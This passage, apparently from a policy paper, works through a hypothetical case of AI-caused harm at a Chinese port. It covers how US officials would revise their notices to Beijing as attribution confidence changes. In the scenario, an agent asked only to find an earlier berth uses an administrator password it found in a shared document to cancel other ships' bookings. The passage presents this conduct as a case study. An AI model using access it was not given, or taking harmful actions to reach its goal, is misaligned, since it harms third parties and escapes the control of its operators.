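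The cloud company disconnects the server, and American officials send their first notice before the deadline. A developer has tested a sample of the agent's answers, with the same accuracy as in the earlier example of 500 candidate models, and matched them to a model that an American company rents to customers. Later notices correct this guess about which model the agent used.

| | 6 hours | 48 hours | 14 days |
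|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A single test matches an American rented model. The match has about a 16% chance of being right. | The match is probably wrong, with about a 1% chance of being right. The server holds a model of unknown origin. | The model is an altered version of a Chinese open-weight model. Confidence is above 99%. |
| Operator | The account is in the name of a freight company in Ohio. Someone may have stolen it, so confidence is low. | The freight company admits running an agent on the server. Officials judge its account about 75% likely to be true. | The freight company was the operator. Its records, the cloud company's and the port's agree. Officials put their confidence at 95%. |
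| State | No known link. Officials have asked two American agencies, which knew nothing, and are asking others. | Every agency asked denies involvement. Officials have found no instruction from any government. | There is still no evidence of government involvement. Officials cannot completely exclude it. |
| Action | The server is offline. Washington asks Beijing to save the port's logs. | Investigators have copied the server's disk under a warrant. | Washington explains how the agent got in and asks what the Chinese developer knows about similar behaviour. |

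The drop from 16% to 1% comes from the American developer's own records. If the agent had used the rented model, the developer would have found the requests in its records, say, 95% of the time. It searched and found none. The chance that the agent was using the model is therefore:

(0.16 × 0.05) / (0.16 × 0.05 + 0.84) = about 1%

The calculation does not cover a stolen copy, which would leave no requests in the developer's records. Washington should mention that possibility separately until investigators have examined the model on the server.

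The later examination also shows how the mistake happened. The freight company had downloaded a Chinese model and trained it further on answers from the American one, so its writing resembled the American model's. A comparison of the weights, like Zhu and colleagues' second test, linked it to the Chinese original. The company had asked the agent to find an earlier berth for a delayed ship, and nobody had told it to attack the port. The agent had found an administrator's password in a shared document and cancelled other ships' bookings to make room.

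Each notice should number its findings so that officials can correct them individually. The 48-hour notice would withdraw the finding about the model, explaining that the developer's records contained no requests from the server, and would keep the finding about the account. If Washington instead sent a new description of events, Beijing would have to work out what had changed and might suspect that American officials were protecting an American company.

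The result would have been much worse if the duty to notify had depended on the developer's nationality. Washington might have stayed silent at six hours, when the chance that the model was American was only 16%. By 48 hours it would have had stronger grounds for silence, because the rented model was almost certainly not involved. After 14 days it could have argued that the original model was Chinese and that Beijing owed notice of an attack on its own port. Meanwhile, Chinese officials would have known only that a server in Ohio had stopped their ships.

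Beijing might still suspect that the freight company worked for an American intelligence agency. The port's own logs would help Beijing check, because they would show what the agent searched for and which bookings it changed, and the American side could not have altered them. If the agent had only looked for an earlier berth, the logs would fit the company's story. That story would not explain why the agent had also copied files on naval traffic, if it had, and Beijing could then send a second question with those log entries attached.
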